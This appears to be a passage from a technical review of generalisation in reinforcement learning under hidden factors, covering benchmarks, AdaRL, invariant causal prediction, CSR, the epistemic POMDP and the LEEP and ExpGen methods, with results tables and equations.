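Neither of the last two agents is a true upper limit on performance, although researchers often call them oracles. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, tested a method that infers the hidden factors from a short window of recent steps. In unseen domains, it performed 11.5% better on average than an agent given the true values. The two agents also used the information differently. The oracle's network received the values alongside the state, whereas the new method used its estimate to generate some of the policy network's weights.

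### When training in the test domain is not best

An agent trained in the test environment can also do worse than one trained in a different environment. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) built 60 variants of simplified Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In many of them, they added small random numbers to the transition probabilities, so the game occasionally jumped to a state that the normal rules forbid. They trained one agent in the altered game and another in the normal game, then tested both in the altered game.

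Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and Bono and colleagues averaged the results over 500 agents. The second agent scored higher in many variants, under both low and high noise. The same happened in Pac-Man when the altered game had ghosts that could teleport. Bono and colleagues compare this to a tennis player who learns the strokes indoors before playing in the wind.

No policy can do better in the altered game than that game's optimal policy, so the result must come from how the agents learn. A likely reason is that noise makes it harder to estimate each action's value from limited experience.

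In other cases, the agent trained in the normal game did worse. In these cases, the combinations of state and action that the two agents tried during training differed more from each other on average. Training in the normal game seems to help as long as it covers the situations that arise in the test.

The main experiments used small games and algorithms that store a separate value for each state-action pair, though Bono and colleagues report consistent results with DQN in Pac-Man. The agents saw the full state of the game, so the study did not test whether the effect holds when an agent has to infer a hidden factor. Its results still show that researchers should not assume an agent trained in the test domain achieves the best possible score.

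### Scoring, and the trouble with the gap

The obvious score is the average return in the test domains. Many papers also report the generalisation gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{return in training domains} - \text{return in test domains}$$

A smaller gap sounds better, but an agent can achieve it by getting worse in training:

| Agent | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 20 |
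| B | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Random actions | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Agent B's gap is a quarter of agent A's, but B performs worse everywhere. Packer and colleagues' results contain a similar case. PPO succeeded in 78% of episodes at the default factor values and in 48% on their combined measure of extrapolation. RL² built on PPO fell only from 22% to 21%, because it had barely learned the tasks.

The gap also depends on how hard the test domains are. If they contain lighter blocks than the training domains, there may be no gap even though the agent handles new blocks poorly. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging methods mainly by test return. They would use the gap to distinguish between methods with similar test returns, or when a user needs assurance that performance will not drop after deployment.

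Regret avoids some of these problems because it compares an agent with the best policy for the same domain, but researchers seldom know that policy. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) constructs tasks, some of them partially observed, around a known optimal solution and measures agents against it.

### Three early test beds

Packer and colleagues varied only the transition function, through factors such as a pole's length, a robot's power and the friction in its joints. Agents saw the state but not the factor values. Each agent trained for 15,000 episodes, with the factors either fixed at default values or drawn from a range, and then ran 1,000 test episodes. The table gives average success rates over the six tasks for some of the agents. A2C is another policy-gradient algorithm, and EPOpt concentrates training on the episodes with the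 lowest returns.

| Agent | Default values | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| RL² with A2C | 46% | 46% | 34% |

Simply training on varied domains was enough for fairly good interpolation. The specialised methods were unreliable. EPOpt improved PPO but mostly failed to learn when combined with A2C. Results also differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. On a one-legged hopping robot, PPO fell from 86% at the default values to 40% in interpolation and 10% in extrapolation.

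The extrapolation column is the geometric mean of three success rates, two of which come from agents trained at a single setting. It therefore mixes the effect of leaving the training range with the effect of training without variety. In the extreme domains, every factor lies outside the moderate range at once, so it is unclear which factor caused a failure there.

CausalWorld, a robotic manipulation benchmark that Ahmed and colleagues released in 2020, gives researchers much finer control. Kirk and colleagues catalogued 55 environments and found that only CausalWorld makes it easy to vary the starting state, transitions, observations and rewards together. It was not built as a zero-shot benchmark, so researchers have to add a suitable split. Across the catalogue, 42 environments vary the starting state and 29 the observations, but only 20 vary the rewards and 19 the transitions. One reason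 is that rearranging or repainting a scene takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

Cobbe and colleagues introduced Procgen, a set of 16 arcade-style games, in 2020. A program generates each level from a random seed, and the levels differ in layout and appearance. In the standard test, an agent trains on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps and then plays levels from the full range of seeds. This is a good way to detect whether an agent has memorised its training levels.

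Generating levels from seeds is a poor way to find out why an agent failed. A new seed can rearrange the whole level, so the researcher cannot change one feature and hold the rest fixed. The researcher also cannot request an unseen combination of familiar values, because seeds have no order and no separate dimensions. Apart from the training budget, a researcher can vary only the number of training levels. To learn more, someone would have to label the levels by hand or examine the generator's internals.

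More training levels do not always help. *DRED* (2024) describes an experiment on the Procgen game Miner in which an adaptive rule chose how often the agent practised each level. The agent did worse on the training set as a whole than one that practised all levels equally, and its test score stopped improving even as the number of training levels grew. The generalisation gap did not reflect this harm, so the paper proposes a second measure for the loss caused by uneven practice.

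Kirk and colleagues favour combining generated content with content the researcher controls. In Obstacle Tower, for example, a program generates the floor plans and the researcher sets the visual style. This combination provides enough variety to prevent memorisation and still lets the researcher experiment on one factor.

### Newer benchmarks with hidden factors

Benad and colleagues tested their method on their own Actuator Inversion Benchmark, in which hidden factors alter the transition function. Most of its tasks have two such factors. In one version of the cart-pole task, the factors are the pole's length and a switch that reverses the effect of every motor command. The agent observes the state but must infer the factors from how its actions change it.

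For each task, Benad and colleagues drew 20 domains for training, 20 for interpolation and 20 for extrapolation, with no domain in more than one set. They ran 10 episodes per domain and, in most experiments, repeated training with 10 random seeds. In unseen domains their method beat domain randomisation by 58.1% on average. The benchmark deliberately includes tasks in which no fixed way of acting can suit every domain, so this figure does not indicate the benefit for ordinary changes of mass or friction. A reversing switch has only two positions, so once both have occurred in training, a test can extrapolate only in the other factor.

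In Wibowo and colleagues' own test bed, an agent crosses a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and sees only a small window around itself, so part of the ordinary state is hidden. After 250 episodes, the experimenters change one of five things: the starting positions, the observations, how the policy's choices become actions, the transitions or the rewards. DQN, A2C and PPO responded differently to the changes, and none was best for all five. The agents continue to learn after the change, so the experiment measures how well they recover rather than zero-shot transfer.

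Factors can also change during training. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) adds schedules for these changes to CARL, a collection of tasks with adjustable factors. These schedules improved generalisation, even though the agents did not visit a wider range of states.

### When there is little left to infer

A test can vary a hidden factor without requiring the agent to remember anything. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small grid where a hidden wind pushes the agent in one direction throughout each episode. Every episode starts in the same corner, so the agent can infer much about the wind from its current position. When the agent moves along the wall that the wind pushes it against, the wind has no visible effect, and knowing about it would barely improve the next prediction.

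Smirnov and colleagues measure what they call predictive headroom, which is how much better an ideal predictor of the next state would do if it knew the factor in addition to the current state and action. They collected 5,000 episodes of random actions in each of three environments. The middle columns of the table leave out any clues that the current state gives about the factor, and the last column includes them.

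| Hidden factor | Fixed set of reference states | States the agent visited | Visited states, with clues counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Chance that an action fails | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Location of a force that attracts the agent | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

Headroom is low in all three environments, but for different reasons. The chance of failure has little effect on the next state. Wind and the attracting force have large effects, but the agent's position or velocity already provides most of the information needed for prediction. When Smirnov and colleagues moved the agent to a random cell every two steps, the headroom for wind rose from 0.078 to 0.723. The moves removed this information, though they also changed which states the agent visited.

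These figures are for one-step predictions under random actions, and the study trained no policies. A trained agent would visit other states and might need to plan much further ahead. Even so, if a memoryless agent matches a recurrent one on a benchmark with hidden wind, memory may still help with other hidden factors, because in this case the agent can infer the wind from its own position. Smirnov and colleagues propose reporting the headroom alongside the list of randomised parameters.

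## Which changes call for a different policy

A robot that has learned to push blocks may face a slicker floor, a dirtier camera lens or a new rule about which target earns reward. The slicker floor calls for a gentler push. A new poster on the wall behind the table changes every image the camera records, but the robot should push as before. An agent that can tell which changes call for a different policy has much less to adjust in a new domain. *AdaRL* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for identifying these changes and a method that adapts only to them.

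### Separate factors for each kind of change

AdaRL models domain $k$ with three groups of factors: $\theta^s_k$ for the transition function, $\theta^o_k$ for the emission function and $\theta^r_k$ for the reward function. The hidden state consists of several variables $s_{i,t}$, and each has its own equation:

$$\begin{aligned}
s_{i,t} &= f_i\big(c^{s \to s_i} \odot s_{t-1},\; c^{a \to s_i}\, a_{t-1},\; c^{\theta \to s_i} \odot \theta^s_k,\; \varepsilon^s_{i,t}\big)\\
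o_t &= g\big(c^{s \to o} \odot s_t,\; c^{\theta \to o} \odot \theta^o_k,\; \varepsilon^o_t\big)\\
r_t &= h\big(c^{s \to r} \odot s_{t-1},\; c^{a \to r}\, a_{t-1},\; c^{\theta \to r} \odot \theta^r_k,\; \varepsilon^r_t\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The $\varepsilon$ terms are random noise. Each $c$ is a mask of ones and zeros that marks which inputs have any effect. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so a zero removes that input from the function. The functions and masks are the same in every domain, and only the factors differ. If a link exists in only some domains, the mask keeps it, and the factor's value can switch it off in the others.

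The masks determine which state variables and factors the policy needs. A state variable matters if it affects the next reward or another state variable that matters. A factor matters if it affects the reward function or a state variable that matters.

Suppose a robot earns more reward the closer a block is to a target, while a fan turns and a lamp shines in the background. The block's velocity affects the reward indirectly, by determining the block's next position. Mass and friction also matter because they affect velocity. The policy can ignore the fan's speed, which affects only the fan's angle, because that angle influences nothing else. It can also ignore the lamp's brightness, which enters only the emission function.

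Huang and colleagues prove that the variables and factors selected in this way are sufficient for learning the best policy in every domain, and that no smaller set is. The proof assumes that the graph accounts for every dependence in the data and that no influences cancel exactly, a condition called faithfulness. Even under these assumptions, the claim of minimality is too strong. The rule selects any factor that could matter, including one that only scales the reward. Doubling every reward changes the reward function but not the ranking of policies, so such a factor does not affect what the agent should do.

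According to the rule, a factor that enters only the emission function never calls for a different policy, because changing it changes only the observations.

### Learning one policy for all the factors

The agent first acts at random in each training domain, and a network learns the model from the recorded observations, actions and rewards. An LSTM infers the hidden state from the history. The rest of the network uses that state and the domain's factors to predict current and next observations and rewards. Each domain has its own factor values, which the network learns along with its weights. Training penalises unnecessary links in the masks and unnecessary differences between domains.

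Q-learning then trains a single policy on all the training domains together. Its inputs are the state variables and factors that matter:

$$a_t = \pi^*\big(s^{min}_t,\; \theta^{min}_k\big)$$

In a test domain, the agent gathers a few samples and uses them to estimate the factors, keeping all network weights fixed. It can then act without further policy training, so this is a form of few-shot adaptation.

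Huang and colleagues tested AdaRL on modified versions of cart-pole and Pong. The agents saw one image at a time, which did not show velocity. In the gravity experiment, the agents trained on gravity values of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the extrapolation test used 55. The table gives average scores over 30 random seeds, with 50 samples from the test domain. PSM is a method that learns similar representations for states that call for similar behaviour.

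| Test domain | Function that changes | Oracle, trained there | Pooled training | PSM | AdaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, gravity 55 | Transition | 408.6 | 69.7 | 273.8 | 353.4 |
| Cart-pole, image noise 2.75 | Emission | 4,465.2 | 1,002.8 | 2,740.9 | 3,640.9 |
| Pong, rotated 270° | Transition | 19.86 | 6.40 | 10.82 | 15.75 |
| Pong, white background | Emission | 19.78 | 8.26 | 17.66 | 19.03 |
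| Pong, image shrunk by a factor of 9 | Emission | 19.01 | 6.60 | 8.45 | 17.82 |

AdaRL closed 84% of the gap between pooled training and the oracle on gravity, and 69% on rotation. Without the learned masks, its scores fell to 298.6 on gravity and 12.67 on rotation. AdaRL's advantage over other adaptive methods was less certain. On gravity, a meta-learning method called MTQ scored 330.6, which was not statistically significantly different from AdaRL's score.

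AdaRL is most useful when data from the test domain are scarce. In the appendix to a preprint of the paper, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) report that it scored 198.4 at gravity 55 with 20 samples and 410.6 with 10,000. With 10,000 samples, PSM scored 457.3, higher than both AdaRL and the oracle.

The rotation test does not clearly separate interpolation from extrapolation. The training angles were 0° and 180°, and the paper treats 90° as interpolation and 270° as extrapolation. Because angles wrap around, 270° also lies between the two training angles.

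Rotation can also be modelled as a change to either the emission function or the transition function, depending on what the state variables describe. If they describe positions relative to the paddle's track, rotation changes the picture but not the game. It then enters only the emission function, and the rule implies that the policy can stay the same. If they describe positions on the screen, rotation changes the directions in which the ball and paddle move, so it enters the transition function and the policy must depend on it. Both models predict the same images, but they differ in whether the agent adjusts for rotation when it infers the state or when it chooses an action.

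### Changes to the reward

The preprint's appendix also covers changes to Pong's reward rule. In one set of domains, the reward was $k_1 d/L$, where $d$ is the distance from the centre of the paddle to the point where the ball hits it and $L$ is half the paddle's length. In the other set, it was $k_2 L/(d+3L)$. Only the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ varied between domains.

| Reward rule in the test domain | Oracle | Pooled training | AdaRL, 50 samples | AdaRL, 50,000 samples |
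|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, interpolation | 7.98 | 3.19 | 5.81 | 7.93 |
| Linear, extrapolation | 9.61 | 5.19 | 6.12 | 8.94 |
| Non-linear, interpolation | 7.62 | 2.85 | 5.84 | 7.57 |
| Non-linear, extrapolation | 41.36 | 21.73 | 29.92 | 41.25 |

The pooled scores come from the 50-sample comparison, in which AdaRL significantly outperformed pooled training in all four tests. In three of them, it did not significantly outperform any of the three other transfer methods, and MTQ scored slightly higher than AdaRL on the extrapolated linear rule.

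These tests do not show that AdaRL can switch to a different policy when the reward rule requires one. Changing $k_1$ or $k_2$ multiplies every such reward by the same number, so the best policy is the same throughout each set of domains unless the game also gives some fixed reward.

A test with two simulated robots, a cheetah and an ant, was better because their reward depended on how closely they matched a target speed, and a new target speed requires different behaviour. With 50,000 samples, AdaRL scored −81.7 on the cheetah, compared with −86.5 and −89.8 for two meta-learning methods, and 106.8 on the ant, compared with 95.7 and 100.4. The gains were modest and took far more data than the 50 samples in the headline results.

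### Recovering the structure from data

The rule is useful only if the agent can learn the right masks. Huang and colleagues prove that data determine the masks if the agent observes the states. In a POMDP the states are hidden, and for that case they have only partial tests. One of these tests covers the hidden reward bit. Suppose that an agent acts at random and its observations have the same distribution in every domain. If the actions that precede a given reward differ between domains, then only the reward function has changed.

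Such tests depend on faithfulness, which fails when real changes cancel each other out, as in the earlier example where a mirrored camera hid the change in the agent's starting side.

The preprint cautions that the learned model may not be the true one. Better representation learning alone does not solve this problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) notes that even methods with formal guarantees about their representations do not specify which variables are causal or what an intervention would act on.

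### When only the observations change

The tiger problem is a simple test of the claim that a change in the emission function needs no new policy, because the accuracy of the hints affects only that function. An agent that could see the tiger would open the other door at once, however accurate the hints were, so the claim is correct for that agent.

An agent that has only the hints must decide how many to wait for. Opening a door has a positive expected reward once the odds that the tiger is behind the other one exceed 10 to 1 (a probability of 100/110). Each hint multiplies or divides these odds by $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is its accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.85, that factor is 5.67, so the agent needs a lead of two hints, which gives odds of 32 to 1. At 0.6, the factor is only 1.5, and the agent needs a lead of six, which gives 11.4 to 1.

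If the agent kept its old policy of opening a door at a lead of two, it would choose correctly only 69% of the time, and its average reward would fall from about +4 to about −28 a round. That is −5.7 per step, which is worse than the −1 per step it would get by listening forever. The agent gets the highest average reward per step by waiting for a lead of nine, rather than opening a door as soon as the expected reward turns positive, but it still loses about 0.8 per step.

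AdaRL handles part of this problem. Its LSTM receives the observation factors, so it can learn to give less weight to an unreliable hint. But the policy does not receive those factors, and the state it does receive is a single sample from the inferred distribution. In the tiger problem, that sample would be "left" or "right", which does not show how sure the agent is. A learned state with many variables might carry some of this information, but the method does not ensure this.

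Giving the policy the full belief would not be enough either. Suppose one round remains and the agent is 93% sure where the tiger is. Opening the other door now has an expected reward of 2.3. Listening first lowers the expected total to 1.3 if hints are useless and raises it to 9 if they are always right. The belief is the same in both cases, but the best action differs because the emission function determines how much the agent can learn by listening.

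The claim does hold for a policy that acts on beliefs when a change only recodes the observations. Hints that are wrong 85% of the time are as informative as hints that are right 85% of the time. The agent must interpret them the other way round, but it should act as before at any given belief. A new background colour in Pong is a similar change if the ball and paddles stay visible. Noise is different if it hides the state. In the cart-pole experiment, the agent trained in the test domain scored 8,640 at a noise level of 0.5 and 4,465 at 2.75. The heavier noise may have hidden the pole's position, but it may also have slowed learning.

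In *Disentangling Latent Representations in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Haket (2025) treats a change in observations as irrelevant to the task if it preserves the relationship between the state and the best policy. This works for the colour changes in Haket's experiments. In the tiger problem, less accurate hints also preserve that relationship, yet an agent that relies on them should wait longer before opening a door.

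### Keeping only what is stable

If a change is irrelevant, an agent can try to ignore it instead of estimating it. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) study families of domains that share states, transitions and rewards, and differ only in the emission function. In a block MDP, each observation also determines the state that produced it. Noisy hints violate this definition because either hint can occur in either state.

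A variable's direct causes predict it the same way in every domain, as long as its own mechanism does not change. A feature that merely correlates with the variable may predict it well in one domain and badly in another. The method therefore compares the training domains and keeps the features whose relationship to the variable is stable. It starts with the causes of the reward, then looks for the causes of those causes, and continues until it finds nothing new. In cart-pole, position and angle are enough to predict the reward, but predicting the return also requires their velocities.

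Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting features are sufficient throughout the family. For any action, two observations that agree on these features have the same expected reward and lead to the same distribution over the next features. The search uses the same recursion as AdaRL's selection of state variables, but a block MDP has no domain-specific factors left for the policy to use.

The exact version of the method assumes linear relationships, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of variables. For images, Zhang and colleagues instead train a network to split each observation into a shared part and a domain-specific part. A classifier predicts the domain from the shared part, and training penalises the network when the prediction is correct.

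One experiment added a misleading input to a cart-pole task. The input was a copy of one state variable, multiplied by 1 or 2 in the training domains and by 3 in the test domain. Noise added to the original variable made the copy a cleaner signal during training. Over 10 seeds, the proposed method had a much smaller generalisation gap than pooled training. This shows that two training domains can be enough to expose a misleading input, although a small gap alone does not show that the agent performed well.

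The results were less consistent when camera angles changed. The task was to predict an expert's actions from images, and the method's error grew more slowly than that of ordinary single-domain or pooled training. However, an older technique called invariant risk minimisation did better after extensive tuning. It looks for features on which the same predictor is best in every domain.

The guarantee does not cover many of the changes that matter most in robotics. The appendix to *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* requires that domains differ only in variables that do not directly or indirectly affect the reward. Changing a block's mass breaks this condition because it alters how the block moves towards the target.

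The appendix also gives a lower bound on the error when different states can produce the same observation. Suppose half the domains have a mirrored camera, both sides are equally common, and being on the left is worth 10 points more than being on the right. The same image is then equally likely to mean either side, so no estimate from the image alone can have an average error below 5 points. An agent with memory can do better because it can move and work out which camera it has.

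Huang and colleagues object that invariance discards useful information. As the number of training domains grows, fewer features may be stable across all of them, so collecting more varied data can leave the agent with less information to use. The hidden reward bit is an extreme case. No relationship between action and reward holds in both domains, so a policy that relied only on stable relationships could do no better than guess.

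This objection does not apply to a true block MDP, where the discarded features have no bearing on the best policy. It applies when the same approach is used in a family where mass, friction or the reward rule varies. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* describes a common version that penalises a representation if its relationship to the estimated return differs between domains. With blocks of different masses, that relationship should differ, because the same position and push lead to different outcomes. The approach remains in use. For example, *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling* (2026) cites WMC, a method that applies the invariance principle to world models, which learn to predict what will happen next.

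The Pong results partly fit this account. PSM, which is also designed to find what domains have in common, came close to AdaRL when the background turned white but fell well behind when the picture was rotated. The results for image size do not fit. Shrinking the picture changes only the emission function, yet PSM scored 8.45 and AdaRL 17.82. A network may fail to learn a stable representation from the four image sizes used in training, even when one exists.

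### When the test domain contains something new

AdaRL assumes that the test domain introduces no new factors or links. This assumption fails in CoinRun, a platform game where easy levels have only a few stationary obstacles and harder levels add enemies that attack the player. A model with no variable for enemies cannot represent them by changing the values of its existing factors.

*Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called CSR. In a new task, CSR first adjusts only the factors and measures how well the model predicts the next observation. If the prediction error is no higher than it was at the end of the first task, the agent keeps its model and reuses its policy. Otherwise, CSR adds new state variables, trains the new parts of the model and fine-tunes the policy.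 It also removes variables that the masks mark as unused.

Yang and colleagues compared CSR with AdaRL and with Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model without explicit causal structure. The agents played four versions of cart-pole in sequence, with a maximum score of 500. The results are averages over five runs.

| Task | Dreamer | AdaRL | CSR | Steps CSR needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500.0 | 500.0 | 500.0 | 50,000 |
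| New mass and gravity | 397.6 | 468.0 | 500.0 | 2,000 |
| Friction between cart and track | 311.6 | 410.0 | 500.0 | 4,000 |
| Additional forces available | 356.3 | 407.5 | 500.0 | 10,000 |

AdaRL came closest to CSR when only mass and gravity changed, the case it was designed for. It did worse when the task involved friction or new actions. CSR adapted to these changes with further training, which took far fewer steps than training on the original task.

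CSR also had the highest average score in each of five selected Atari games, with tasks that varied in game mode and difficulty. In Alien, it scored 1,587, compared with 1,148 for AdaRL and 1,010 for Dreamer. AdaRL scored below Dreamer in the other four games, so modelling the changes as factors did not reliably help when the games changed in less orderly ways.

The test for new variables measures only errors in predicted observations, so it can miss variables the agent needs. If the reward rule changes and the images do not, the error stays low and CSR adds no variables, even if the new rule depends on one the model lacks. A small but deadly enemy might also have little effect on the average error across an image. In the friction task, Yang and colleagues coloured the track segments to show where friction differed, which made the change easier to detect.

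CSR does not fully solve the problem of recovering hidden structure either. Yang and colleagues prove that data can determine the hidden state variables, up to a rescaling of each one. But the proof assumes that the current observation and the reward that follows are enough to recover the state. A single image of a moving cart does not meet this condition if the cart's velocity affects neither the image nor the reward. The guarantee for the factors also requires transitions to be linear.

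## Why few training environments leave the right behaviour undetermined

In the examples so far, agents lacked information because their observations omitted something, such as a block's mass or the accuracy of a hint. An agent can also lack information when its observations are complete, if it trained in too few environments to learn what they mean. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to find and feed the otters in a zoo. The robot can follow a hand-drawn map to the otters or peek through the window of each habitat. Peeking succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo.

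In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so following the map earns the most reward. If it then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better in a new zoo by peeking. Training doesn't reward it for learning this, because peeking earns less than following the map in every training zoo.

### From limited training to a POMDP

The general argument has four steps:

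1. Training covers a limited set of situations. Many candidate environments fit everything the agent experienced there but differ elsewhere.
2. In the test, the agent acts in one of these candidates without knowing which.
3. The candidate stays the same throughout the episode, and the best action may depend on it.
4. A fixed, unseen quantity that affects the best action is a hidden part of the state. The agent therefore faces a POMDP at test time, even if each candidate is an ordinary MDP.

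Ghosh and colleagues call this the epistemic POMDP, because the hidden part comes from the agent's limited knowledge. Let $D$ be the evidence from training and $P(M \mid D)$ the resulting belief over candidates $M$, where each candidate is a whole family, including levels the agent has never played. Each episode starts by drawing one candidate from this belief, and that candidate determines the transitions and rewards until the episode ends. The state is the pair $(M, s)$, but the agent observes only $s$. This is the same as folding a causal factor into the state, with the environment's identity in place of the factor.

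If nature draws the true environment from the agent's prior, then for any policy $\pi$,

$$J_{po}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected return. The right-hand side is the expected test return, so the best policy for the epistemic POMDP is also the best policy for the test. The proof takes one line, since both sides average the same returns over the same belief. The demanding part is the condition that the prior is right.

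The third step does not apply if one policy is best in every candidate, because the agent can then follow that policy and ignore the uncertainty. Being best in almost every candidate is not enough. Suppose an action earns 1 per step in 99% of candidates and loses 199 in the rest, while waiting always earns 0. Always taking the action is optimal with 99% probability, but it averages −1 per step, which is worse than the −0.5 from choosing at random between acting and waiting.

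*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) distinguishes the epistemic POMDP from meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on a distribution of tasks and faces a newly sampled task each episode. The epistemic POMDP has one true environment, and its distribution describes only what the agent doesn't know about that environment.

### A guessing game with numbers

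Ghosh and colleagues tested the argument on a game built from FashionMNIST, a set of labelled pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent sees a picture and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent guesses again for the same picture, up to 20 times.

Suppose the agent's training supports three labels for a new picture, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the agent repeats its top guess, it is either right at once or wrong 20 times:

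$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -8$$

If it works through the labels from most to least likely, it makes at most two mistakes:

$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.3 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times (-2) = -0.5$$

| Strategy | Needs memory? | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the top guess | No | −8.0 |
| Guess all three labels equally often | No | −2.0 |
| Best random guessing without memory | No | −1.7 |
| Top guess once, then guess at random | Yes | −1.2 |
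| Elimination | Yes | −0.5 |

A better classifier would help less than one might expect. An agent that repeats its top guess would need that guess to be right 97.5% of the time to match the return of an agent that eliminates wrong guesses and whose top guess is right 60% of the time.

The agent is certain of the label of a training picture, so repeating a guess and eliminating wrong labels both earn 0, and training return cannot favour elimination. Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN on 10,000 pictures, and it learned to repeat its guess. Two modified agents, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that used elimination, matched its training performance and did better on new pictures.

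*Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), a plain-language account of the work, describes the same failure in mazes. An agent that sees the whole maze from above may still misjudge a move and walk into a wall. The picture doesn't change, so a deterministic, memoryless policy repeats the move, and the agent never gets out.

### What the best policy requires

Elimination requires memory of which labels have already failed. Without memory, the best policy is to choose labels at random, each with probability proportional to the square root of the belief in it, which here gives 47%, 33% and 19%.

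The best policy may also take actions that are suboptimal in every candidate environment. Ghosh and colleagues prove this for memoryless policies. Suppose there are two equally likely candidates, where action A earns 1 in the first and loses 2 in the second, action B does the reverse, and waiting earns 0. A and B both average −0.5, so a memoryless agent should always wait, even though waiting is not the best action in either candidate. An agent with memory could try A once and learn which candidate it is in. But even with memory, the best policy can still include actions that are suboptimal in every candidate. In the tiger problem, the best policy starts by listening, which an agent that knew where the tiger was would never do.

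This rules out finding the best policy for each candidate and picking among their actions, because none of those policies would ever listen.

Adding randomness everywhere does not solve the problem either. Suppose a path has 50 forks, the goal lies at the end of either the all-left or the all-right route, and any other ending sends the agent back to the start. The best memoryless policy chooses at random at the first fork and then keeps going the same way, which succeeds in half of all attempts. A policy with at least a 10% chance of straying at every fork succeeds in at most 0.3% of attempts. A policy with no randomness does well if the goal is at the end of one route but never reaches it if it is at the end of the other. The agent needs randomness only where it is uncertain, but a fixed amount of noise is the same everywhere. Ghosh and colleagues identify some goal-reaching problems where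 a standard bonus for randomness gives the optimal memoryless policy, but only for a particular belief about the goal.

### LEEP

Computing a belief over all possible game levels is out of reach, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with four policies. Their algorithm is called LEEP, short for linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP. It draws levels at random from the training set, with replacement, to make four overlapping sets. Each set stands in for one candidate environment. PPO trains one policy $\pi_i$ on each set, with an added penalty for disagreeing with a combined policy $\bar\pi$:

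$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_i) = \mathcal{L}^{PPO}(\pi_i) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \bar\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big], \qquad \bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_j \pi_j(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_j \pi_j(a' \mid s)}$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty discourages a policy from memorising levels that the other policies were not trained on, because memorising them would make its behaviour differ from theirs.

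Because the combined policy uses a maximum, an action favoured by only one policy can still be likely. Suppose three policies choose left with probability 0.95 and the fourth chooses right with probability 0.95. An average of the four would go left 72.5% of the time, but the combined policy goes each way half the time. When all four choose left with probability 0.95, the combined policy does too. LEEP therefore acts more randomly where its policies disagree, as the argument implies it should.

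Ghosh and colleagues compared LEEP with PPO on four Procgen games, using 200 training levels, five random seeds and the same total number of environment steps. LEEP achieved clearly higher test returns in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish it matched PPO and varied less between seeds. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test return fell during training and ended below that of the untrained random policy, while LEEP's showed no such decline.

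Both the penalty and the maximum contributed to LEEP's test return in Maze. Four policies without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, and replacing the maximum with an average also lowered the return.

### The prior, and what came after LEEP

The equality between return in the epistemic POMDP and test return assumes a correct prior, and nobody knows the correct prior over Procgen levels. LEEP specifies no prior and instead resamples levels the agent has already played. If a test level contains something absent from all of those levels, all four policies may make the same mistake. Ghosh and colleagues call LEEP a "crude approximation", and GPU memory limited them to four policies.

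LEEP also lacks memory. Its combined policy depends only on the current image, so it can act randomly when uncertain but cannot rule out a move that has already failed. In the guessing game, its best possible return would be −1.7 rather than −0.5.

*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) improved on the random moves. Its method, ExpGen, trains an ensemble to earn reward and a separate policy to visit as many different states as possible. At test time, the agent takes an action if the ensemble agrees on it. Otherwise the agent explores until it reaches a place where the ensemble agrees again. With 200 training levels, ExpGen solved 83% of new levels in Maze, where the previous best was 66%, and 74% in Heist.

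ExpGen works because exploring transfers better than seeking reward. In Maze, the generalisation gap was 1.7% for the exploring policy and 38.8% for a policy trained on reward. In Jumper, the gaps were 8.5% and 27.5% respectively. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that reward leads to specific behaviour that an agent can memorise, whereas exploration is more varied.

An experiment with 128 training mazes also showed that memory alone isn't enough for an agent to generalise. The walls and the goal were hidden, so the agent had to find its way by bumping into things. A recurrent agent solved 85% of the training mazes, apparently by working out which one it was in and recalling the route. In new mazes, where it had no route to recall, it did about as well as a random policy.

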